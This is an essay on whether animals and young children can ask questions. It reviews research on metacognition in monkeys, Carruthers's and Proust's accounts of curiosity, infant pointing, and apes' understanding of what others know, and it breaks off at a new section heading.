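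The researchers also used a single tube with no opening in the middle. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* reports that monkeys rarely went to the middle of this tube, even when they had not seen which end the food went into. So uncertainty alone did not draw them to the middle. They seem to have understood where they could see the food from, but that is knowledge about tubes rather than about their own minds.

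Other species do worse. Capuchin monkeys have failed tests in which they should look before choosing, and pigeons have failed to seek out a picture they needed for a matching task. These failures are a problem for Carruthers and Williams, who think that all mammals and birds have questioning attitudes. They suggest that capuchins prefer to try everything quickly, whereas macaques are more cautious. That may be true, but differences in style could explain away almost any failure, and the idea would be more persuasive if they could use it to predict which species would look.

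### Monkeys that request hints

The experiment that comes closest to asking involved a computer. Herbert Terrace, who had doubted that the chimpanzee Nim could make sentences, reported it with Kornell and Son in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007). They first had macaques bet on their own answers. In one task, a monkey saw a series of pictures and then had to find one of them among nine on a screen. Before learning whether it was right, it could place a risky bet, which won or lost three tokens, or a safe bet, which always won one. It could exchange tokens for food. The monkeys made the risky bet more often when they had chosen correctly.

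In another task, monkeys had to learn to touch a set of pictures in the right order. They could touch an icon for a hint, which marked the next picture, but they got a less attractive treat if they used hints to complete the sequence. They used many hints at first, and fewer as they learned the order.

On the metacognitive reading, the monkeys requested hints because they knew they did not know which picture came next. Carruthers could say that they had the question *which picture comes next* and had learned that touching the icon would answer it. Alternatively, perhaps no picture attracted them much at first, so they touched the icon because it reliably led to food. As they learned the order, the right picture would become more attractive than the icon. This explanation is harder to apply to the bets, which the monkeys placed after choosing a picture.

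Subias and colleagues say there is now a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Much of the evidence comes from experiments designed to rule out learned habits, but Carruthers agrees that the animals are making flexible decisions. He and Williams propose a different test, in which people would search for information while judging how confident they were about something else. If searching requires metacognition, these judgements should disrupt the search more than an equally difficult task that does not involve thinking about one's own mind. Carruthers and Williams predict no such extra disruption.

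### A fuel gauge for knowledge

There is a middle position between thinking *I don't know* and simply not knowing. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defends the idea of procedural metacognition, in which an animal uses feelings to monitor and control its own thinking without having any concept of thinking. For instance, when an answer comes quickly and easily, a person tends to feel confident before she has considered whether she knows it. The brain learns from experience how well signs such as speed and ease predict success.

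Some of Proust's best evidence comes from experiments on rats by Adam Kepecs and colleagues. A rat smelled a mixture of odours, chose according to which was stronger, and then had to wait several seconds for any reward. It could give up and start again at any point. Rats were more willing to wait after a correct choice than after a mistaken one, even when the mixture was the same. The smell alone therefore cannot explain how long they waited, and Proust thinks they relied on a feeling of confidence based on how the decision had gone.

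Carruthers and Williams explain most such results without monitoring. In one experiment, chimpanzees had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier and then go to a dispenser before their food disappeared. They tended to go early when they had chosen correctly. Carruthers and Williams say that a chimpanzee only had to judge that the picture it touched was the one it had seen before, without judging how good its memory was.

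They also cite a study in which Nicholson and colleagues gave adults with and without autism two tasks. In one, similar to those used with monkeys, participants could skip difficult trials. In the other, they reported their confidence in words. Performance on the two tasks was almost unrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others at skipping difficult trials but were worse at judging their confidence. This suggests that monkeys that skip difficult trials are not showing the ability people use to report what they know. But Proust can accept this, because she thinks procedural and conceptual metacognition are separate abilities.

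Carruthers worried that Proust's definition would make metacognition trivial, since the brain monitors many processes, including every arm movement. Proust replies that a feeling of uncertainty is different because the animal can use it or ignore it when deciding what to do. She thinks much of the remaining dispute is about terminology, and that questioning attitudes may be a kind of procedural metacognition.

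Carruthers has since moved towards her position. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, which sets out his later view, gives the example of a chimpanzee that hears one high-ranking male threaten another. In her brain, signals for *the first will win* and *the second will win* build up and suppress each other. Carruthers first held that she becomes curious when neither signal gets strong enough to produce a prediction. He now thinks that a separate signal for ignorance competes with them, partly because curiosity often starts too quickly to depend on the other signals failing first. He accepts that this makes the process metacognitive, but only in an innocent sense, because the signal has only this function and gives the chimpanzee no idea of herself as ignorant.

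So the third premise of the argument from metacognition must be about thoughts that represent knowledge as knowledge. The premise is then plausible for most animals, but the argument works only if wanting to know requires such thoughts, which Haziza denies.

### Curiosity without a question

Carruthers's later theory also drops the questions. One reason is that even a simple question seems to require general concepts. A bee can represent a particular place, but *where* is a more general idea. Another reason is that curiosity fades gradually. A rat pup explores a new maze less and less as it gets used to the place, but if its question were simply *what is around here*, finding one corner would answer it. A question about all the landmarks it needs to find its way around would avoid this problem but seems too sophisticated for a rat.

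Curiosity also competes with other motives. Someone who meets a bear may be both afraid of it and curious about what it will do. The bear's approach seems bad to her, but it is unclear what it would mean for the question *what the bear will do* to seem good. If getting the answer is what seems good, curiosity starts to look like a desire for knowledge again.

On the new theory, the ignorance signal directly produces urges to approach, sniff or look. The brain predicts what these actions will be like and marks them as attractive. If the animal learns something from them, the learning is rewarding and makes it more likely to repeat them when it is next curious. As the rat pup gets to know the maze, the ignorance signal weakens and so does the urge to explore. We can still say that the pup wants to find out what is around it, but according to this theory that is only our interpretation of its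 behaviour.

If this is right, a cat that meows to find out where its food is might be investigating, as it does when it sniffs, rather than expressing a question it already had in mind. The meow could still be a question. If signals for the left-hand box and the right-hand box are competing in the cat's brain, those signals correspond to the possible answers, and an answer from Ann would settle the competition.

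### From searching to asking

An ape that looks into a tube is not asking anyone where the food is. As Holbo puts it, "opening my eyes is not employment of the interrogative mode." Even language-trained chimpanzees tend to look for themselves. When people asked them to name the food in a closed box, they looked inside first if they had not seen it go in. Because looking was so easy, they had little reason to ask.

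To ask a question, an animal has to signal to another individual in order to get an answer. Carruthers thinks even this doesn't have to involve thoughts about what that individual knows. In Proust's summary of his view, a tourist can ask a guide what a particular bird is without representing the guide as having knowledge, because asking is just a direct way to get the information.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes how a child might learn to do this. An adult reading a story wonders aloud what the little bear will do, then turns the page, and the child finds out. The child learns that words like these come before discoveries and starts to use them when she is curious. But in this example she gets the answer from the page, so she still has to learn that she can get answers by directing the words at someone. She might learn that by watching one parent ask the other when he will be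 home and get a useful reply. According to the paper, however, learning in this way takes some understanding of language and of minds. An animal without that understanding would have to learn from its own successes.

Ann and Bob's cat could do so. Suppose it has not seen which of the two boxes contains its food, but has learned that people point when it meows at them and that the food is usually where they point. It can then meow at Ann expecting to find out where the food is, just as an ape expects to find out by bending down to look into a tube. The cat needs no insight into Ann's mind to do this.

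This expectation would not be enough. The pigeon Jack may also have expected a reply, but ignorance apparently did not make him peck. A questioning attitude, or the urge to investigate that replaces it in the later theory, would supply what he lacked. If the cat meows because it does not know which box has the food, stops when Ann points, and goes to that box, it has made an information request. We can reasonably call that asking, unless asking requires more than getting information from someone by signalling for it.

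The monkeys that requested hints may have had a question and an expectation, but they had nobody to ask. They would have behaved the same way if a person behind the screen had been marking the pictures, and it would be strange to say that they were asking him. To ask Ann something, the cat would have to treat her differently from an icon, for example by going to find her, waiting until she was looking, and meowing again if she had not noticed. The cat would need some sensitivity to Ann's attention to do this, but not to what she knows.

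Such a cat would make mistakes about whom to ask that a person would not, such as relying on Ann when only Bob had seen where the food went. A philosopher who thinks that askers must be guided by what the addressee knows could say that the cat is only using Ann as a tool rather than asking her anything. But a tourist who asks the first person he sees, without considering whether she lives there, has still asked her something.

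If asking needs no model of another mind, pets should ask questions all the time. Perhaps they don't because people seldom give them information by itself. An owner who hears a meow usually fills the bowl, so the cat learns to meow to get food, not to find out where it is. Alex the parrot and the Gardners' chimpanzees lived among people who answered questions. This may be why some of the best reports of animals asking questions come from research with them, though the researchers were also listening for questions more closely than most owners do.

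## Whether children need a theory of mind to ask

Children start asking questions very young, so their questions can help test whether asking requires thinking about what other people know. If a two-year-old asks "What's that?" before she can think of her mother as knowing things, then asking does not require that ability, and an animal could ask without it too. If she already has that ability, her questions do not show whether asking requires it, because she may be using it when she asks.

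The test depends on when children begin to ask and when they begin to attribute knowledge. Neither date is easy to fix.

### From pointing to "What's that?"

Babies begin to point at things for other people at around 12 months. Psychologists have traditionally sorted these points into two kinds, as Kovács, Tauzin and colleagues explain in *Pointing as Epistemic Request* (2014). Some mean roughly "Give that to me!" and others mean "I like that". A baby might also point in order to be told something.

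Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026), in *Growing Communicators*, looked for gestures of this third kind in home videos of 47 toddlers aged 13, 18 or 23 months. In an hour of video per child, the toddlers started 2,817 exchanges by pointing, reaching, or giving or holding out an object. About half were attempts to share interest or feelings, and 40% were requests for objects or actions. Another 8.3%, or about five per toddler, were attempts to get information or help. The researchers may have missed some requests for information because they treated unclear gestures as sharing. But the 8.3% also includes requests for help that don't seek information, such as when a child holds out a jar for her father to open. They also mention a study by Guevara and colleagues of 21 babies in nurseries, which found information seeking as early as 10 months, though it made up only 1.4% of the babies' gestures.

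Rising intonation doesn't reliably show when children begin to ask questions. Jordania took it as a sign that babies ask questions before they are one, but Reimchen and Soderstrom (2017) say in *Do Questions Get Infants Talking?* that infants also use it in requests. A baby who babbles with a rising pitch may just want to be picked up.

Questions in words are easier to recognise. In a 2007 monograph, Michelle Chouinard analysed every question in recordings of four children aged 14 months to five years. The children often asked for information and usually got it. When they didn't, they kept asking, even if the adult was paying attention to them. We lack this kind of evidence for the parrot Alex, who might have said "What color?" only to get a reaction.

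Writers usually quote a rate of 76 questions an hour from Chouinard's research, although *Young Children’s Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms* attributes that figure to a diary kept by parents. The rate applies to hours spent talking with adults, so we can't multiply it by a child's waking hours. The sample of four children is also small, and children whose parents let researchers record them may get more conversation than most.

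A child's first questions can be as ambiguous as an ape's. *Reference as an Interactive Achievement* describes a German child, Lea, who at 24 months pointed to a picture and said "Ist das?" ("Is that?"). Her mother, who evidently thought Lea could name it herself, replied "Tell me." According to the paper, children start to use questions that adults asked them months earlier from about 23 months. Lea may have wanted to know what the picture showed, or she may have been playing her mother's role in a familiar game.

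### What false-belief tests leave out

In a standard false-belief test, a child watches Ann put some chocolate in a cupboard and leave the room. Bob then moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Ann will look for the chocolate when she comes back. Three-year-olds tend to say the drawer, where the chocolate is. From around four, children usually say the cupboard.

Lea was asking her mother about pictures two years before that age. So if these tests show when children begin to understand false beliefs, asking does not require that understanding. Some psychologists think children understand false beliefs much earlier. *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs* (Tauzin, Call and Gergely, 2024) cites several experiments in which babies seemed to expect people to act on outdated beliefs. If these psychologists are right, children may already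 understand false beliefs when they start asking questions.

But asking requires a child to understand, at most, that someone else may know something she doesn't, and the standard test requires more. To predict where Ann will look for the chocolate, the child has to set aside what she knows about where it is and reason from Ann's belief, which the child knows is false. When the child asks Ann where the chocolate is, she has no answer of her own to set aside, and she doesn't have to work out what Ann's answer is.

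Tests of knowledge are simpler. One person might look inside a box while another only lifts it, and the child has to say which of them knows what is inside. Aguirre, Brun and colleagues (2021), in *How do we interpret questions?*, cite evidence that children can answer questions about what other people know from the age of three. That is still later than "Ist das?", but the child also has to understand the word "know" and the experimenter's question, so she may notice what other people know before she can talk about it.

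Babies' gestures suggest that they notice it earlier. Kovács and colleagues cite evidence that 12-month-olds sometimes point to inform an adult who seems not to know something. In experiments by Tauzin and colleagues, 18-month-olds learned that a toy set off music and lights when an adult dropped it into a tube. They then had to show her which of two objects they wanted. When the toy was behind the other object, pointing straight at it could have picked out the wrong one, so the babies often raised an arm to point over the other object or moved their arm to the side to point around it.

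Later experiments hid both objects under covers. The babies pointed at the toy more often, and adjusted their points more, when the adult did not know where it was or was mistaken about where it was. Dogs and apes repeat a signal until it works when they want something, and the babies could have been doing the same. Tauzin and colleagues argue against this explanation because such persistence depends on a partner's failure to respond, whereas the babies' adjustments depended on what the adult had seen.

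In these experiments, though, the baby knew something that the adult didn't. An asker is in the opposite position, called egocentric ignorance, of not knowing something that the other person might know. A baby who has seen a toy go under a cup can picture it there and register that the adult did not see it. If she doesn't know what is in a closed box but thinks her mother does, she has to credit her mother with an answer that she doesn't have herself. This might be harder, and a baby who can recognize that an adult missed something may not yet be able to do it.

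Babies start to point for information at about the same age as they start to respond to what others know, so there is no clear period in which children ask questions but cannot attribute knowledge. Children's questions are strong evidence against the idea that asking requires passing a false-belief test, but they can't show that asking requires no thought about knowledge.

### Pointing in order to learn

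In 2007, Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra proposed in *Infant pointing* that one-year-olds point mainly to get information from knowledgeable adults. On this view, a baby who points at a dog is asking something like "What is that?" Two later experiments tested the idea.

*Infant pointing serves an interrogative function* (Begus and Southgate, 2012) describes an experiment in which 16-month-olds met an adult who named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly, for example by calling a cat a ball. The infants pointed more for the adult who named things correctly. If they had only wanted someone to share their interest, her accuracy should not have mattered much.

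This suggests that the babies treated some adults and not others as sources of information. It does not show that they thought the accurate adult knew anything, because they could have learned only that she was usually right, as Ann and Bob's cat might learn that Ann usually points to the right box. Each baby also met only one adult, so those who met the inaccurate one may have pointed less because an adult who calls a cat a ball puzzled them. Puzzlement would be a less likely explanation if babies who had both adults in front of them pointed for the accurate one only when they saw something unfamiliar.

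Kovács and colleagues instead varied how an adult responded when babies pointed. In their first experiment, 32 babies aged 12 months sat on a parent's lap facing an adult, while puppets popped out from a curtain behind her, one at a time, for eight trials. She ignored each puppet until the baby pointed at it, then looked back and forth between the baby and the puppet. With half of the babies, she also smiled, nodded and said the Hungarian equivalent of "uh-huh". With the other half, she reacted to the puppet with surprise, delight, disgust or fright.

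The babies who got the second kind of response pointed on 83% of trials, compared with 64% for the others. The groups pointed about equally often at first, and the difference emerged as the babies learned what response pointing would get them. The babies kept pointing even when the adult reacted with disgust or fright. They pointed on 95% of trials after a negative reaction and 81% after a positive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hearing an adult say "Yuck" should disappoint a baby who wants the adult to share her pleasure in a puppet, but it is informative to a baby who wants to know whether the puppet is nice.

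However, the babies may have preferred a livelier adult to one who said "uh-huh" to everything. A second experiment, with 32 other babies, controlled for this. The adult named every object in the same tone of voice, using a different word each time. Half of the babies heard words they probably knew, such as "kitty" for a cat in boots, and the rest heard invented words. The babies pointed on 67% of trials when they heard familiar words and on 86% when they heard new ones.

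This is good evidence that babies like to hear something new when they point, but they may find a strange word entertaining without wanting to learn it. Kovács and colleagues admit that pointing might help babies learn even if that is not why they point, but they see no reason to accept this view until someone offers another explanation for the pointing. Liking new sounds is one such explanation, though it fits less well with Begus and Southgate's work, in which the inaccurate adult's words should also have been surprising.

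To decide between these explanations, we need to know whether babies learn from the answers. In 2014 Begus, Gliga and Southgate reported that babies learned more when an adult responded to their pointing by showing them how to use the object than when the adult demonstrated an object they had ignored. We would expect this if pointing is a way to ask. But people also remember more about things that interest them, so a baby who pointed purely out of excitement might have learned just as well.

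None of these experiments required the babies to think about what the adult knew. Adults tend to talk when a baby points, whether or not the baby makes a sound, so a baby has many chances to learn that pointing gets people to talk. She could then point, as Carruthers suggests, because she is curious and has learned that pointing is a way to find out.

### Showing that one doesn't know

The psychologist Paul Harris thinks children's questions involve much more than this. In a passage from his book, reproduced in Playvolution HQ's *Trusting What You're Told*, he says children who ask a question recognise their own ignorance, can conceive of possible answers and realise that other people can help them choose among them. A child who asks what something is called, for instance, has to suppose that it has a name and that the other person can supply it.

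Some of Harris's evidence comes from how children show ignorance. In a 2017 review, he, Deborah Bartz and Meredith Rowe describe how toddlers who don't know something look towards an adult, shrug or turn up their palms, and increasingly say "I don't know". *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* gives figures from a study of 64 American children, filmed every four months between the ages of 14 and 42 months. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to show ignorance, and by 42 months almost half had. They began to say "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months.

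Most children first give a conventional sign that they know they are ignorant at about the same time as they ask their first questions in words, but later than they start pointing. If a baby who points at 12 months is already asking, she is asking well before most children give any such sign.

An experiment by Louise Goupil and colleagues, reported by Medical Xpress (2016), shows that toddlers can make good use of help before they can say much about what they know. The toddlers had to remember where a toy was and point to the place, sometimes after a long delay, and some could ask a parent for help. After long delays, those who could ask made about as many correct choices as those who had to decide alone, but far fewer wrong ones. Asking at random would have reduced correct choices as well as wrong ones, so they must have asked mostly when they would otherwise have been wrong.

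Goupil and colleagues conclude that the toddlers could tell when they were uncertain and communicate it. But we can explain their behaviour the same way we explain why apes look into tubes. A toddler who cannot remember where the toy is has no strong urge to point to either place, so she turns to the parent who usually helps. She is also as likely to mean *get it for me* as *tell me where it is*.

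Older children still act on their ignorance better than they describe it. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, varied what three- and four-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children were fairly accurate about their ignorance when deciding whether to tell another person what was inside, but when asked directly whether they knew, they tended to say yes. They had already been asking questions for a year or two, so asking probably doesn't depend on a judgement that they still often got wrong. It might depend instead on a feeling of uncertainty of the kind described by Proust, one of Kim's co-authors.

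### How listeners work out what an asker wants

We might expect people to be stricter when they interpret someone else's question. A person looks for her phone only if she realises that she doesn't know where it is, so a listener working out what she is asking about should consider what she is aware of not knowing. Aguirre and colleagues call this awareness "Socratic ignorance". They tested whether listeners consider it or only what the asker doesn't know.

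In a video, an actress put two strange objects into two boxes in the middle of a table and left. A hand then moved each object to another box nearby. The actress came back, looked around and asked "Where is the tralet?" The viewers had never heard the word "tralet" and had to decide which object it meant.

In the first version, she could see one of the objects in its new box but not the other, so she was presumably asking about the one she couldn't see. Of 16 children aged five to seven, 15 chose it. In the second version, she could see neither object. She could see that one of the boxes she had used was now empty, but the back of the other box blocked her view into it. She therefore knew that one object had gone and had no reason to think that the other had moved. Only 31 of 56 children chose the object she knew was missing, about what we would expect from guessing.

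Of the 17 children who did best on separate tests of reasoning about what people know about their own knowledge, only nine chose correctly, so an inability to reason this way doesn't fully explain the children's difficulty. Adults did better in the second version, with 45 of 64 correct in one experiment and 53 of 64 in another, but they were less sure of their answers than adults who saw the first version.

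A third version tested the two ways of interpreting a question against each other. An actor could see one object in its new box but could not see that the other had moved. He should have thought he knew where both were and had no reason to ask about either. Yet 59 of 64 adults thought he was asking about the object he couldn't see. When a further experiment let people answer "None of the above", 57 of 64 still chose that object.

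Aguirre and colleagues conclude that people interpret questions mainly by keeping track of what the asker knows, and pay less attention to whether she knows she is ignorant. They point out that this shortcut rarely does much harm, since a listener who misinterprets the question usually still tells the asker something she didn't know. An even simpler rule, that people ask about things they can't see, would explain the children's success and the adults' answers in the third version.

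These experiments are about listeners, so they don't show what an asker has to think. But they suggest why adults find it natural to answer a baby's point. A father who sees his daughter point at an unfamiliar animal only has to notice that she doesn't know its name. He can tell her it is a llama without considering whether she realises that she doesn't know, and his answer will be just as useful to her either way. Adults' habit of treating babies' points as questions is therefore weak evidence that babies understand their own ignorance, just as an owner's long reply to "dog why dog" is weak evidence about Bunny.

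### The same standard for babies and animals

Early pointing gives good evidence for the first two of the five things that asking might require. Babies point more when pointing has brought them something new and when the adult has been accurate. They may also attribute knowledge to the adult, but the experiments on pointing for information do not show this. They probably don't need to understand false beliefs to ask. To learn whether babies intend the adult to recognise that they are asking, researchers would have to find out whether babies ever hide that they want to know something, as older children sometimes hide that they are helping.

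Anyone who calls these pointing gestures questions is therefore using a fairly low standard, and should apply it to animals as well. If a one-year-old did what Beatrix Gardner said her chimpanzees did when they signed "that what?", most psychologists would say the child was asking for an object's name. So if Gardner's description is accurate, we can't dismiss the chimpanzees' signs merely because they might have been playing or copying, since the same could be true of Lea.

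One could give babies the benefit of the doubt because they will certainly ask real questions later, as Scott-Phillips does with Gricean intentions. This makes it reasonable to look for the beginnings of asking in babies, but it does not tell us what they can do at 12 months. A baby who kicks her legs will walk later, but we don't conclude that she is walking now. Crediting her with thoughts about her mother's knowledge requires evidence from what she does now, and the same evidence should count for an ape. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, report behaviour much like that of babies who point to inform adults. If this behaviour shows sensitivity to ignorance in babies, it is hard to see why it should not in bonobos.

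The choice of categories can also create a difference between children and apes. Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh sorted Kanzi's utterances into requests and comments. If Karadağ and colleagues had done the same with their toddlers, the 8.3% of gestures that sought information or help would probably have been counted as requests. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that seeking and giving information may be unique to humans, because there is no evidence that other animals do either with members of their own species. Limiting the evidence to exchanges within a species excludes everything that a chimpanzee or a parrot might have asked a person.

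Even if the same standard were applied to both, children would ask far more often than animals. The four children Chouinard studied repeatedly asked for information about many things and persisted when they did not get it. The best case from an ape is a single conversation about the name of a box.

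## Whether animals know that another knows what they do not

When Lana asked Tim Gill for the name of the box, she may or may not have thought that he knew it. Jordania holds that no animal could have had that thought, and that this is why animals don't ask questions. Carruthers holds that Lana didn't need the thought in order to ask. If animals can recognise that someone else knows what they don't, Jordania's explanation fails, but Carruthers could still be right that an animal can ask without recognising this.

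Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on what apes understand about other minds, but most put the ape in the opposite position to an asker. Typically, the ape watches a person hide food, and the experimenters test whether it can tell that a rival hasn't seen this. An asker lacks the information herself and has to recognise someone who has it, a situation called egocentric ignorance.

These two thoughts have different structures. Let *L* mean that the food is in the left-hand box and *R* that it is in the right-hand one, and let K mean "Bob knows that". If Ann and Bob's cat saw the food go into the left-hand box while Bob was out, it could think:

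*L* ∧ ¬K *L*

If the cat couldn't see which box Ann used, but saw Bob watching her, it would have to think something more complicated:

(*L* ∧ K *L*) ∨ (*R* ∧ K *R*)

A cat that knows where the food is can think that Bob doesn't know by taking a fact it already has and adding that Bob missed it. To think that Bob knows where the food is when the cat itself doesn't, the cat has to keep open the possibilities that the food is on the left or on the right, and credit Bob with knowing whichever is correct. An animal might be capable of the first thought but not the second.

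### Knowledge before belief

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, argue that primates can do both. They think representing what others know is simpler than representing what others believe, and comes first. Many philosophers have instead analysed knowledge as true belief plus something extra, which suggests that an animal would have to understand belief before it could understand knowledge.

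They pick out four marks of knowledge. People can know only what is true. A true belief isn't enough, since someone can be right by luck. John may think he has a house key in his pocket because he put one there. If that key fell out but he has forgotten another one in his other pocket, his belief is true, but he doesn't know that he has a key. Knowledge also isn't tied to one sense, since we can get it by seeing, hearing or working something out. Finally, others can know things that we don't. We can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing ourselves.

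According to Phillips and colleagues, apes have repeatedly passed tests of whether they can tell what others know, while the evidence that they understand beliefs is mixed. The contrast is clearer in monkeys. When rhesus monkeys saw a person watch an object go into one of two boxes, they looked longer if she then reached into the wrong one. When the object moved while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she reached into. They seemed to expect someone who knew where the object was to reach for it there, but to have no expectation about where someone who was mistaken would reach.

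Phillips and colleagues think the main use of this ability is to learn from others. Their reply to commentators, *Actual Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who has hidden cookies from you. Recognising that she knows where they are doesn't help you much to predict where she will go, because you don't know which place she has in mind. It is much more useful if you want her to lead you to them. On this view, the ability evolved to support something close to the thought an asker needs, that someone else knows what you don't.

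Some commentators thought the account gave apes too much credit. Tomasello suggested that apes represent others only as acquainted with particular objects. Kampis and Csibra considered how this might work. A chimpanzee could mentally tag a piece of fruit as something its rival has seen, but only if it already represents the fruit as being there. Tags would therefore be enough for a chimpanzee that knows where the food is to keep track of what its rival has seen, but apparently not for one that doesn't know where it is.

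*Actual Knowledge* answers that apes have succeeded even when they were ignorant themselves, and cites the 2008 experiment by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello. This is a poor example, because the chimpanzees watched the experimenter hide every piece of food. Evidence that apes can tell when another knows something they themselves do not has to come from other experiments.

Phillips and colleagues don't claim to explain why humans learn so much more from each other than apes do. They agree with Richardson, a commentator, that an ability we share with other primates can't explain human culture, and they say their proposal does little to explain why people communicate so much more. So even if they are right about apes, an ape could have the thought required to ask a question and seldom act on it.

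The evidence they review also comes only from primates, as the philosopher Walter Veit objects in *The evolution of knowledge during the Cambrian explosion*. He thinks animals began to represent what others know more than 500 million years ago. If so, parrots and dogs might do it too, but we can't conclude that they do from their ancestry alone.

### The knower and the guesser

Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1990), in *Inferences about guessing and knowing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, put chimpanzees in roughly the position of an asker. One person, the knower, hid food in one of four cups. The chimpanzee could see him hiding it but not which cup he used. Another person, the guesser, waited outside the room. When the guesser came back, the knower pointed to the right cup and the guesser to a wrong one. The chimpanzees learned to choose the cup the knower pointed to.

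The chimpanzees took many scores of trials to learn the task, and they found out after each one whether they had chosen correctly, according to *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001). They could therefore have learned to trust whoever had stayed in the room without understanding why staying made someone a better guide.

Povinelli and colleagues tried to rule this out with a new version in which both people stayed in the room while a third person hid the food. The knower watched, and the guesser covered his head. The chimpanzees still favoured the knower. But a chimpanzee that finds out after every choice whether it was right can learn a new rule, such as avoiding people who cover their heads. Its first few choices are much better evidence than its average score, because it has had little chance to learn by then.

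Later studies did not reproduce the original result. In 1994 Povinelli and two other colleagues tested another group of chimpanzees, which followed the guesser as readily as the knower. Call and two colleagues also failed to reproduce the result in 2000, even with a procedure they had designed to be easier.

Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees didn't understand what the helpers were trying to do. Chimpanzees normally compete for food that one individual can keep for itself, so they may not expect someone who knows where it is to tell them. This would explain how they could fail these tests even if they understand what others know. But if they don't expect to be told, they would also have little reason to ask, as Tomasello's account of ape communication suggests.

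Chimpanzees have also had trouble choosing a person who could see them. In experiments by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, they begged more from a person facing them than from one whose back was turned, but begged just as readily from a person with a bucket over his head as from one without. Krupenye and Call's *Theory of mind in animals* cites several studies with better results, in which apes used visible gestures more when a person was facing them, or moved round to the front of a person before gesturing. These studies show that apes are sensitive to a person's attention, but not that they are sensitive to what the person knows.

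### Following a rival's reach

The closest test of egocentric ignorance in apes involved a rival instead of a helper. In *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes*, Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) had a human competitor watch an experimenter hide a reward in one of two containers. In one condition, the chimpanzee or bonobo could see that the competitor was watching, but not which container the reward went into. The experimenter then swapped the containers while the ape and the competitor watched. When the competitor reached unsuccessfully for one container, the ape usually chose that one.

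Phillips and colleagues conclude that the apes took the competitor to know where the food was when the apes themselves did not. When the experimenters had shown the apes that the food was in one container and a person reached for the other, the apes went for the food, so they were not blindly choosing whatever a person reached for.

This control does not rule out another simple explanation, that apes go where they have seen food and otherwise go where someone is reaching. Captive apes have seen people reach for food thousands of times, so they could have learned that a reach indicates where food is. To rule this out, we would want to know whether they also followed the reach of someone who had not seen the food go in.

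The experiment came close to this in another condition, where the experimenter swapped the containers while the competitor was away or had turned around, so the competitor reached for the wrong one. Children with an average age of five correctly chose the other container, but the apes did not. An ape that understood knowledge but not false belief would have had no reason to prefer either container, because the competitor no longer knew where the food was. An ape that followed reaches only because it had no better clue would have chosen the container he reached for.

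Some apes may have trusted the reach less when the competitor had left the room during the swap. They looked at the other container more often than they did when he had seen the swap. They didn't look more often when he had only turned around. Krachun and colleagues suggest that the extra looks may reflect an implicit or uncertain understanding of his mistake. The looks could also reflect uncertainty about whether he still knew, which is all an asker would need. Either way, the competitor revealed his information by reaching, and the ape did nothing to get it from him.

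### What the rival has seen

The evidence is stronger when apes know where the food is and have to judge what a rival knows. In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008), two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a table with three cups on it. An experimenter put a piece of food in each of two cups. The subject saw her hide both pieces, but its competitor saw her hide only one. The two then took turns choosing a cup, and neither could see the other's first choice.

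If the competitor chooses first, it will probably take the piece it saw, so the subject should pick the other one. If the subject chooses first, both pieces are still there and it can take either. Ten chimpanzees did 12 trials of each kind. When they went second and chose a cup that had contained food, they picked the piece that only they had seen in 62 of 105 trials, or 59%. When they went first, they did so in 57 of 115, or 50%.

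The difference is statistically reliable but small. Six-year-old children picked the hidden piece about three-quarters of the time when they went second. Still, the chimpanzees don't seem to have learned the strategy during the test. Eight of the ten picked the hidden piece the first time they went second, and the group did no better in the second half of the test than in the first.

Taking turns also helped to rule out what Kaminski and colleagues call the evil eye hypothesis, that a chimpanzee treats any food a competitor has looked at as forbidden. A chimpanzee that did this would avoid such food whether it went first or second. The subjects avoided it only when they went second, so they seem to have used what the competitor had seen to infer which cup it had probably emptied.

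Kaminski and colleagues were answering a doubt about earlier experiments by Hare and colleagues, in which chimpanzees competed more directly. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee were in cages on either side of a third cage, where an experimenter placed food behind one of two barriers. The subordinate could always see the food. The dominant couldn't see it when the contest began, but in some trials had watched the experimenter put it there. The subordinate got a head start, so it couldn't simply react to what the dominant did.

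In the 2001 version, nine subordinates took part in 33 different pairings. Eight got more of the food when the dominant had not seen the experimenter hide it than when the dominant had, and the ninth showed no difference. The result was the same when the dominant had seen the food go behind one barrier but had not seen the experimenter move it to the other. The subordinates showed no sign of learning from one session to the next.

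In a second experiment, Hare and colleagues sometimes replaced the dominant chimpanzee that had watched the food being hidden with one that hadn't. The subordinates adjusted their behaviour to the newcomer, so they were evidently keeping track of which individual had seen what. An asker would need to do the same to choose between Ann and Bob. In a third experiment, there were two pieces of food, and the dominant had seen only one. The subordinates did not consistently go for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a change in the nature of the competition, which is possible, but they proposed this explanation only after the chimpanzees had failed.

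Other researchers have also had mixed success with this method. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli could not replicate the results of an earlier version, which tested whether chimpanzees knew what the dominant could see at the time. Kaminski and colleagues say that the testing area in the failed replication was too small for the chimpanzees to compete in the usual way, and that Bräuer, Call and Tomasello replicated the original result when they used the right spacing.

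These experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what others have and haven't seen, which weakens Jordania's claim that they don't recognise what others know. But no chimpanzee in them had to think of its rival as better informed than itself. The subordinate could see the food the whole time and, to avoid a fight, needed to know whether the dominant had seen it too.

### Informing someone who doesn't know

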